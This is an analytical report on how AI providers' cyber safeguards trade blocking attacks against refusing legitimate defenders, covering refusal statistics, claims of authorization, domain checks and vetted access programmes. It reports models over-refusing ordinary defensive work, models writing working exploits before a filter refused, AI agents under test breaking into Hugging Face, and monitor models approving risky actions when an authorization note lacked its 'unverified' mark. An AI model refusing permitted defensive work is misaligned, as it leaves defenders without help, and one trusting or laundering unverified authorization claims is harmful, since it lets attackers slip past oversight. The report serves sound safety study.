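The likelihood ratio of a refusal is the first row divided by the second. A refusal from GPT-5.6 Sol multiplies the odds that the request was harmful by 66, and a refusal from Astra multiplies them by 18. Astra refuses more harmful requests, but its refusals are weaker evidence of harm because it also refuses more harmless ones. Compared with an answer from Sol, an answer from Astra is stronger evidence that the request was harmless, because Astra answers fewer harmful requests.

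The figure of 66 is uncertain because it depends on an error rate of about 1%. If OpenAI rounded that rate to the nearest whole percent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 132, though Astra's would still be lower.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the models refuse at the same rates as in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse 662 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones. Astra would refuse 829 harmful requests and about 47,000 benign ones. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would therefore stop 167 more harmful requests and block about 37,000 more benign ones, or 221 for each extra harmful request stopped. By the rule for when to block, the switch is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than 221 times as bad as blocking a benign one, which could easily be true for help with a biological weapon. If 1 in 50 requests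 were harmful, the provider would block only 11 more benign requests for each extra harmful one stopped.

Astra is stricter than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also separates the two groups of requests better. Its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 78 points, compared with 65 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own biology tests of the models without their monitors show a similar pattern, with a smaller increase in wrongful refusals. Safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while wrongful refusals of benign ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

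SecureBio marked requests rather than users, so its markings may not separate legitimate users from malicious ones. If a model refused a virologist who had a legitimate reason to send a request marked for refusal, this test would count the refusal as correct. SecureBio also noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives vary in risk. A missed refusal can be anything from a vague paragraph to usable instructions.

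### Choosing to block more

Anthropic has openly made the same trade-off. Its classifiers block the content they are meant to stop and, as a precaution, what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk dual-use requests that resemble it. Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models, and accepted more false positives as a result. Fable 5 also has a finer set of categories than Opus and Sonnet. IT Brief New Zealand lists four, which add low-risk dual use and benign use to the two that Anthropic blocks on its other models.

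The wider margin affects people who are not doing security work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic admitted that a new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. One would expect this from a check based on content, because a programmer trying to find out why a program writes outside its memory is looking at the same code, and asking much the same question, as someone who wants to exploit the error.

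*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but did it because misuse could be catastrophic. At that setting, the classifier detects the subject of a query and hardly distinguishes between users, so biologists are sent to the less capable model along with the few people who might be dangerous.

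### Refusing by type of request

A better classifier would refuse the most dangerous requests in a category and answer the rest. CyberDualEval, a set of tests by Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, measures whether current models can do this. It divides each of 430 tasks, built on known flaws and practice challenges, into three requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit. Ten models attempted all 1,290 requests.

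Saebo and colleagues treat every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. But the security experts graded the proofs of concept from one to four, and the main analysis counts the 157 in the lower two grades as safe and the other 273 as risky.

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 1 |
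| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 0.8 |

Five of the seven commercial models refused every proof of concept, so their refusals did not indicate how dangerous a request was. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better but let most of the dangerous requests through. Opus 4.8 refused the less dangerous requests more often than the more dangerous ones.

These models were responding to the type of request. Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding its rate of correct answers to its rate of correct refusals and subtracting 1, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate. A rule that answered every request for analysis and refused everything else would score 0.733. No model beat that rule, and GPT-6 Astra came closest with 0.724.

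The five strict models refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that the test counts as safe. Astra refused the fewest, and almost all of its refusals were of lower-risk proofs of concept. It turned down only 5 of the 430 requests for analysis. Opus 5.5 refused the most, including nearly half of the requests for analysis. A defender who only wanted to understand a flaw could therefore rely on Astra for help, but not on Opus 5.5.

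Of 5,614 refusals by the commercial models, 99.5% came from a provider's filter or a switch to another model, and only a handful came from the model declining in its own words. Astra's filter nearly always acted before the model had done any work, whereas Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) before a refusal. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the model had written a working proof of concept or exploit to its files before the refusal. A provider counting refusals would record these cases as successes, even though an attacker with access to the files would have had the working code.

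Part of the trouble may be that the experts disagree about where the line between safe and risky falls. When two of them graded the same proof of concept, they put it on the same side of that line 82% of the time, and no classifier can agree with all the experts when they disagree with each other. The test also counts every exploit as one that a model should refuse, so a model with a perfect score would refuse an administrator who wants to run an exploit on her own server.

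These refusals stop a lot of defensive work. OpenAI reports that, in a test of useful defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks on an ordinary account and 92% on a vetted one.

### Questions people ask in words

Models refuse much less when people ask ordinary questions than when they ask for working code. Yang and colleagues collected 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, and their experts sorted them into equal groups of benign, ambiguous and high-risk questions. An ambiguous question asks for something dual-use or leaves the user's authorization unclear. The researchers put each question to eight models with no earlier conversation and recorded whether the model helped fully, helped but left out operational details, refused, or gave no answer because the provider had blocked it.

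The 50 ambiguous questions produced 400 results. The models helped fully in 301, helped partly in 76, and refused in 9. The providers blocked the other 14. When the models were cautious, they usually left something out rather than refusing, so counting only refusals would miss most of the caution. Partial help suits an uncertain case better than a refusal because a defender may need only the explanation.

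Yang and colleagues give results for 75 of the questions, 25 each from the benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. The models held back at least something in 0.5% of results for benign questions, 28% for ambiguous ones and 49% for high-risk ones. The likelihood ratio between high-risk and benign questions is therefore high, nominally 98, although the benign rate rests on a single result out of 200. But providers don't need much help with the benign questions. On the ambiguous ones, where attackers and defenders are hardest to tell apart, the rate was much closer to the high-risk rate than to the benign one.

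The answer also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, helped fully with 48 of the 50 ambiguous questions, while GPT-5.6 Terra helped fully with 25. The wording was identical, so the difference comes from how each company built and guarded its model. In a smaller repeated test, about 7% of pairs of answers from the same model to the same question differed in whether they helped fully.

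The preceding conversation mattered more. When Yang and colleagues placed the same ambiguous questions after an invented conversation in which the assistant had already refused, full help fell from 75% to 58%, even though they added nothing about the user. A defender who is mistakenly refused once may therefore be more likely to be refused again, at least until she starts a new conversation.

### The responders at Hugging Face

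Content checks work worst when a user has to show the model an attack in order to stop one, as Hugging Face's staff did with their intruder's log. Any classifier that looks for attack content would find it in that log, which contained attack commands, exploit code, and traces of command and control, the channel through which an intruder directs the machines it has taken over.

The difference was that the staff wanted an account of what the intruder had done, which is not itself an attack tool. A check that judges the response separately from the prompt is more likely to detect this than one that reacts to whatever the user pastes in. It would still not establish who was asking, because an intruder might also want to know what his traces reveal.

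It is uncertain which models did the blocking. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes an unnamed model from a leading American company. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, names Claude Opus and Fable.

Running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face avoid sending the attacker's data, or the stolen passwords and keys in the log, outside the company. The team finished in hours what it would normally expect to take days. SC Media quotes the team advising other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

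The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability. Siddik notes that OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers it uses on its public products, and OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The people cleaning up after the attack did face request checks, and they found help in a family of models with very few of them. When Saebo and colleagues tested GLM 5.3, a later model in that family, it refused none of their 1,290 requests, including the 430 that asked for a full exploit.

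## What a claim of permission is worth, and how permission can be checked

The text of a request rarely shows who owns the system the user wants to test. The user can add a sentence such as "I am authorized to test this", which, if true, gives the provider a fact that no content check could find. But an intruder can type the same sentence as easily as a hired tester can.

### Refusals in a student competition

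*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by the AI company Scale AI, is the main evidence on how models respond to claims of permission. Students wrote its 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, while under attack in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The study tested three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

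| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| With an authorization signal, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without an authorization signal | 11.6% |
| With an offensive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| With an offensive term but no authorization signal | 28.7% |
| With an offensive term and an authorization signal | 50.0% |
| After rewriting to remove the authorization signal | 13.7% |

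Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were most common when students wanted to harden a system against attack (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%), and no model refused a request to analyse logs.

The researchers suggest two reasons a statement of authorization might backfire. It may mark the request as sensitive, or models may have learned to associate it with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. The study didn't test either explanation.

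Its evidence that the statements caused refusals is weaker than the percentages make it seem. A prompt counted as containing an authorization signal if an automatic search found any of eleven terms in it. These included "authorized" and "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), but also "competition" and "our network". A student who asked how to keep intruders out of "our network" would have counted as claiming authorization.

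Students may also have mentioned the competition mainly when they were asking for something that looked dangerous. To separate the two effects, the researchers had a model rewrite prompts to remove the signals but keep the technical request, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's best evidence, but the rewrites changed other words too. In the published example, Llama refused a student who wanted a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama answered the rewritten prompt, which called the competition a "challenge" and replaced the athletes' training with a wish to "enhance our skills". The student doesn't claim to have the network owner's permission in either version.

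The paper also describes the rewritten prompts as ones that models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, chance alone could have lowered the refusal rate, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. Rerunning the refused prompts unchanged would have shown how often that happens, but the paper reports no such test.

Some of the figures are based on very few prompts. The published rates imply that about 135 prompts contained an authorization signal, and that about 10 of those also contained an offensive term, so the 50.0% refusal rate means about 5 refusals out of 10. If the true rate were 28.7%, the same as without a signal, chance would produce at least 5 refusals out of 10 about one time in eight.

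The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, the search flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The two methods matched on 80% of the answers, which implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals. The phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might contain, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high. The researchers call their rates upper bounds, but the overall rate could be about right because the search also missed about 5 refusals among the 100 unflagged answers. Unflagged answers make up 88% of the full set, so at those error rates the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the false ones.

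Because every prompt was legitimate, the study measures only false positives. It can't show how often attackers make the same statements, or whether the statements would have helped them. It does support the narrower conclusion that claiming authorization didn't get these students more help from these models.

### Tests on newer models

Saebo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on five newer models. They took 50 of their tasks, each with its three requests (analysis, proof of concept and exploit), and began each request with one of four introductions. In three of these, they presented the user as a student with a lab assignment, a security engineer reproducing a reported flaw, or a penetration tester whose work was covered by "our agreed scope and written authorization". In the fourth, they told the model that it was taking a benchmark test.

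GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved almost the same with or without an introduction. Opus 5.5 refused every risky request either way, but its help with safe requests fell from 39 of 73 without an introduction to at most 37 with one, and to 27 when the user mentioned a lab assignment. GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, refused 42 of the 77 risky requests without an introduction but only 16 when the user mentioned a lab assignment.

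The same words therefore made one model less useful to defenders and another more useful to attackers. The lab assignment had the largest effect on both, although it contains no mention of an owner's written permission. The models were probably reacting to the general setting. In Terra's case, the reaction may have come from OpenAI's filter instead of the model, since the filter produced 43 of Terra's 44 refusals on these tasks when they had no introduction.

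Each model attempted each request only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. The test also shows only whether a statement changes a model's behaviour, not whether it should. Because the scoring treats every exploit as risky, Terra loses points for helping a user who claims to be a penetration tester, even if a real tester with that contract would have deserved the help.

### When distrust is reasonable

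A statement of authorization could be evidence of malice if attackers make it more often than legitimate users do. In the student competition, only about 6% of prompts contained an authorization signal, even by the study's loose definition. Suppose that 6% of legitimate users make such a statement and that 30% of attackers do, because they expect extra scrutiny. The statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of malice, and it would be correct for a model to respond with more caution.

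If 1 in 1,000 users is malicious, and malicious users are five times as likely as legitimate ones to make the statement, then someone who makes it has about a 0.5% chance of being malicious. Refusing everyone who makes it would therefore turn away about 199 defenders for every attacker. That makes sense only if helping an attacker is about 200 times as bad as turning away a defender.

Nobody has published the two rates that this calculation needs, and both would change with how providers treated the claim. If claiming permission unlocked help, attackers would add the claim to every request, since it takes no effort and they already use cover stories in real operations. If it triggered refusals, defenders would learn to leave it out, and providers would lose honest information about what their users are doing. Without better evidence, a provider has good reason to ignore a bare claim of permission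 but little reason to penalise it.

A user's admission of bad intent deserves more weight than a claim of permission, because falsely admitting bad intent doesn't get anyone more help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for vetted security workers, excludes requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access.

Detail also makes a claim of permission more useful. If a user names the system, its owner and the dates of the test, someone can confirm the claim, whereas "I am authorized" gives a provider nothing to check.

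### What the law counts as permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer crime statute, separates permission from motive. In *Van Buren v. United States*, decided in June 2021, the Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had used his own login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access under the Act by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) explains that an improper motive for using a permitted area is not enough. The majority opinion, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, calls this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren had permission to use the database, so he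 didn't violate the Act despite his corrupt purpose.

Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a policy for federal prosecutors last updated in May 2022, prosecutors don't bring a charge of access without authorization if someone with the authority to grant permission had given it. They must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. An owner can withdraw permission later, for example with a clear written demand to stop. To check permission in the legal sense, a provider would therefore need to know who gave it, whether that person had authority over the system, which parts of the system the permission covers, and whether it still stands.

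Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research. This means testing a system solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. The researcher in the earlier example, who broke into a hospital's server to warn the hospital, might escape a federal charge if her methods were careful enough. But prosecutors would judge what she did, while a provider would have to predict it from her request. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith. The policy also gives researchers no right they can enforce in court.

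### Proof of control over a domain

Several kinds of evidence can support a claim of permission better than the user's word.

| Evidence | Who issues it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Domain check | Whoever can edit the domain's records or its web server | The customer controls the domain |
| Signed scope document | The client who orders the test | Someone agreed to a test of named systems |
| Bug-bounty scope list | The company that runs the systems | Anyone may test the listed systems under published rules |
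| Repository permissions | The service that hosts the code | The user may change the project's code |
| Agent credential | The person or organisation delegating the task | The agent may take certain actions for them |

Companies that sell automated penetration tests already use domain checks. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes how they work in AWS Security Agent, an AI tool from Amazon's cloud business. The customer enters the domain, and AWS generates a token, a string of characters unique to that request. The customer then adds the token to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names, or puts it in a file at a fixed address on the website. AWS tests the domain only if it finds the token. An administrator also decides what staff can test. These precautions matter because, according to AWS, the tool tries to exploit possible flaws as well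 as list them, so running it on a stranger's website would be an attack.

Other companies use similar checks. F5's *Verify Application in Web App Scanning* describes the same two methods and a manual alternative. According to Snyk's *Verify domain ownership*, customers can run a superficial, low-risk scan of things like encryption settings and cookies before proving ownership, but they must provide proof before running deeper tests, where a mistake could do damage.

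A domain check proves that a user controls a domain, which usually but not always means they have permission to test it. Pensar's *Verifying Domains*, the instructions for another testing tool, treats the check as authorization to test. But an intruder who had taken over a company's DNS account or web server could pass it, and so could an employee who maintains the website but cannot authorize security testing.

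A system's domain name also doesn't always show who owns it. Once a customer has verified example.com by either of the two methods, AWS lets it test billing.example.com without another check, although that address might lead to a payment company's machines. Anthropic allows for this by directing outside researchers to other companies' disclosure rules for those companies' systems, "even where under an Anthropic domain". Shared hosting causes a similar problem, because one server may hold hundreds of unrelated websites. The owner of one site can pass the check but can't consent for the other owners, and an exploit that takes over the server affects all of their sites.

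Domain checks also block people who have permission. A hired tester often can't edit her client's DNS records, so she depends on the client to do it. AWS lets customers who are authorized but can't complete the check open a support case and explain why they have permission. An employee then still has to judge a written claim.

AWS can enforce the result of a check because its own service sends the test traffic. A provider has much less control when its model writes an exploit and gives it to the user. In OpenAI's May example, the user asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack a live website and gave only its address. A domain check could have confirmed that the user controlled the site before the model sent anything to it. But it could not have stopped the user from saving the exploit and running it against a different site.

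### Scope documents and bug-bounty lists

Professional testers normally work under a document, signed by the client, that lists the systems they may attack, the methods they may use and the dates of the test. A provider can resolve more of the legal questions with this document than with a domain check. If the client signed it digitally, the provider could confirm that nobody had altered the text, and software could compare each target with the listed systems.

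A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer had authority over everything on the list. The state hired the two testers in Iowa, but officers arrested them in a courthouse that belonged to the county. Documents also go out of date, and a single wrong digit in a network address can put a stranger's machine in scope. Clients may not want an AI company to know which of their systems are being tested.

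Providers currently ask for something less specific. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams that want its more permissive access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a general promise about how the team works, so Anthropic doesn't see the approval for any particular target. Smaller testing firms can submit a redacted statement of work from a past job. This is reasonable evidence that the firm does real work for real clients, but the redacted parts may include the names a provider would need to check a target.

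OpenAI leaves it to users to make sure they have permission. The help page for Daybreak, as its vetted programme is now called, states that approval doesn't authorize anyone to test systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", which closely follows the wording of the American statute. OpenAI can enforce this rule after it discovers a violation, but the rule doesn't help it find violations.

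Permission under a bug-bounty programme is easier to check because it is public. A company lists the systems that outsiders may test, sets rules, and often pays for the flaws they report. A provider could check whether the target is on the list without relying on the user. Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow the rules of its own programme are acting in good faith, though it reserves the final decision.

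But the list applies to everyone, including people who don't intend to follow the rules. A researcher and a thief may probe the same listed website in the same way until one reports the flaw and the other uses it. Public permission also doesn't guarantee a defender much help. Individual bug hunters can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, and Anthropic lists exploit development under a higher tier open only to organisations.

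### Permission for AI agents

AI agents complicate these checks because they act on a user's behalf and may pass part of a task to other agents. A credential for an agent would be a signed, software-readable record of who delegated the task, which agent received it, which systems and actions the permission covers, and when it expires. A service would check the signature and reject any request outside those limits. Many websites already do something similar when a user lets one app read, but not change, a calendar in another.

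Such a credential can prove that the user gave the agent a task, but the user may have had no right to give it. In a related case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). A district court barred the agent in March 2026. According to JOLT Digest, the court distinguished the customer's consent from Amazon's and concluded that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon revoked permission.

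An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The ruling came early in the case and decided who had gained access, so it doesn't establish that a customer's consent always overrides a website's refusal. If other courts follow it, though, the permission that matters will often be that of the person using the agent, whom the website may not be able to see.

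A claim of permission can also lose its "unverified" label as agents pass it along. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them small, as monitors that approve or reject an agent's actions. Each monitor saw a note saying that an action was authorized, either marked as another agent's unverified claim or stated as plain fact. One model approved 9% of risky actions when the note was marked and 98% when it wasn't. When other models summarised or shortened such notes, they often dropped the marking by accident. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims didn't reliably help, because some still accepted them and others began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, rather than in the text.

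### Work where ownership is the wrong test

Much defensive work doesn't touch anyone else's system, so checking who owns the target would be the wrong test. For example, a company that runs React on its website doesn't own React's code, but it can attack a copy on its own machine. An AI provider that required users to prove they owned the code would refuse almost everyone who needed to test it.

A code-hosting service can confirm that a user maintains a project, but maintaining it gives her no authority over the thousands of servers that run the software. OpenAI gives selected maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to its security tools, which is a sensible way to reach people who can repair flaws. But an exploit that a maintainer requests to test a repair would also work on any server that hadn't installed the repair, and an attacker who took over her account would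 get the same access.

Requiring proof of permission wouldn't make sense for malware analysis. The analyst is studying a copy of a hostile file to learn what it does, and she doesn't need approval from the criminal who wrote it. Anthropic includes malware analysis and incident response in its lowest tier, where applicants verify their identity and describe their work but don't have to show that someone has authorized each test.

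During an intrusion, the defender usually owns the affected systems, but proving ownership may not help. Hugging Face's staff could easily have passed a domain check for their own website, but the providers' safeguards could not have used the result to determine what the staff meant to do with the intruder's log.

Ownership matters again if the responders want to act outside their own network. Suppose they learn from the log that the intruder controlled his attack from an outside server. They can study every message that the server sent to their machines, but they would need permission from its owner to break into it, and the owner may be another of the intruder's victims.

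## Vetting people and organisations before loosening safeguards

A provider that can't check permission for every target can check the customer once, then relax its safeguards for that customer's later requests. Banks call this kind of check "know your customer", or KYC. OpenAI and Anthropic have built vetted access programmes around it, which give approved members help with exploits and attack tools that the companies refuse to almost everyone else.

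### From bank accounts to AI models

Before opening an account, a bank confirms who the customer is, finds out who owns or controls a corporate customer, and compares the names with sanctions lists. American banks have done these "know your customer" (KYC) checks for decades. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, had no such duty, so an attacker could rent American servers under a false name and launch attacks from them. In January 2021 an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules to prevent this. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested KYC checks for companies that supply the computing power used to train the most advanced AI models. On 29 January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rules, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

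A rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. According to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, the companies would have to record each customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would also have to refuse or restrict customers they couldn't verify, and certify their procedures to the department every year. The rule had not become law as of March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. VOVE ID reported in May 2026 that it was still not final.

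VOVE ID argues that the rule would also cover companies that sell access to AI models. That is doubtful for ordinary use, because the proposal defines a cloud service as one where customers can run software they choose, and someone who sends questions to a model is using the provider's software. The argument is stronger for services where an AI agent runs the customer's code on the provider's machines.

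A separate American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from evading chip export controls by renting the chips remotely. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, which would be of little use to a provider deciding whether to help with an exploit.

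By 2025, AI policy researchers were proposing differential access, a more ambitious approach than know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A bank uses KYC to keep out customers who fail a check. Differential access is also meant to give defenders better tools than attackers have, so it selects customers partly by how much they could protect and how securely they would keep the tools. The more dangerous the capability, the fewer people receive it. But attackers may get similar capabilities elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, while most defenders are still waiting for access.

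### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with two routes. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer blocks on security work, while a few organisations received more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI named US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the participants, and gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government testers.

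OpenAI said in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" such as KYC, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access. But its help page from June describes a process that relies more on judgement. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities and planned work. It then weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use, and their ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. That last factor comes from the logic of differential access, but it is hard to score objectively and isn't evidence that an applicant is honest. A company that makes widely used security software would score much higher on it than a village clinic, although both have systems to defend.

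In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue gives members OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs. Red gives members models OpenAI trained specially for security, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for developing exploits and testing live defences. Both tiers are open to individuals and organisations. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it started with a limited set of organisations and planned to widen access in stages.

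OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for identification and details of professional use. It describes these measures as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic at first gave its most capable models to a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations that secure the world's most critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that early access was meant to give them time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered vetted defenders looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access.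 On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers and added recent Mythos models to all of them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorized attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
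| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

For Defense Access, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms.

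Red Team Access also requires evidence of offensive security work, and how much depends on the applicant. A testing firm needs only one item from a list, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with nothing from that list needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted work document or client reference from the past year. A company's own testing team must show that the company runs a real security programme. A current security certificate is enough, as is a paid bug-bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also document its own work, for instance with a conference talk or a redacted test report.

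Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Independently verifiable evidence is hard for an impostor to produce. To get past the registration rule, for example, an impostor would have to wait a year or buy an existing company.

But some of the evidence shows skill rather than honesty. A capable criminal can earn a CVE credit by finding and reporting a flaw, and that gets easier as AI models get better at finding flaws. The requirement is more useful against beginners, who may depend most on a model's help. It also links a firm to a public record, so an established firm risks its reputation if a provider catches it misusing the model.

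### Activity barred to everyone

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Most of these are harms no client would hire a tester to cause, so the prohibition should hinder defenders little.

OpenAI's list of blocked activities for Trusted Access in May was closer to the work testers do. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, stealth, persistence (staying inside a system after breaking in), malware deployment, and exploitation of other people's systems. Hired testers often imitate the first three, because a client wants to know whether its staff would notice a real intruder.

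One example in OpenAI's August post comes close to credential theft. The user asked for a Mac program that would get past the system's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused on an ordinary account and in Daybreak Blue, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused in Daybreak Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber started to provide the program. A tester could use it to show what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could use it to steal that data. As in OpenAI's live-website example, the user's vetting took the place of an owner's permission.

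### What approval unlocks

OpenAI has published how often its models complete security tasks at each level of access. The proof-of-concept and red-teaming figures come from Astra's system card, and the advanced-request figures come from the August post.

| Test | Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% | – |
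| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% | – |
| Red-teaming tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% | – |
| Red-teaming tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | – |
| Advanced requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% | – |
| Advanced requests | GPT-5.5-Cyber | – | – | 57.3% |
| Advanced requests | GPT-5.6-Cyber | – | – | 95.0% |

The advanced requests include linking exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. Astra completed 3.5% of them in Daybreak Blue. OpenAI describes this as consistent with its aim of restricting activity outside Blue's scope.

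Blue makes a large difference on the first two tests and almost none on the third because it removes the filters outside GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. The filters appear to block most proofs of concept, as they did in Saebo and colleagues' tests. The trained refusals block most of the advanced requests, so members need a different model for those, which Red provides.

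Most of the gap between 1.5% and 95.0% seems to come from GPT-5.6-Cyber's greater willingness to help. It is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at some of this work, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a test of turning a browser flaw into a full exploit under the standard step limit. It also did better in a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote reports that were too short.

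Approval can help a legitimate team a great deal. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI chose to publish his comment, so it isn't evidence of a typical result. OpenAI also used the model to find more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges in one popular operating system. An attacker with the same access could look for similar flaws and keep them secret.

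Approved users still get some mistaken refusals. Anthropic warns that, while it adjusts its safeguards, members may see blocks on work that their tier allows.

### How well vetting selects honest users

The completion rates in the table measure how much approval loosens the safeguards. They would be the same whoever OpenAI had admitted to Daybreak, so they don't show whether it approved the right people.

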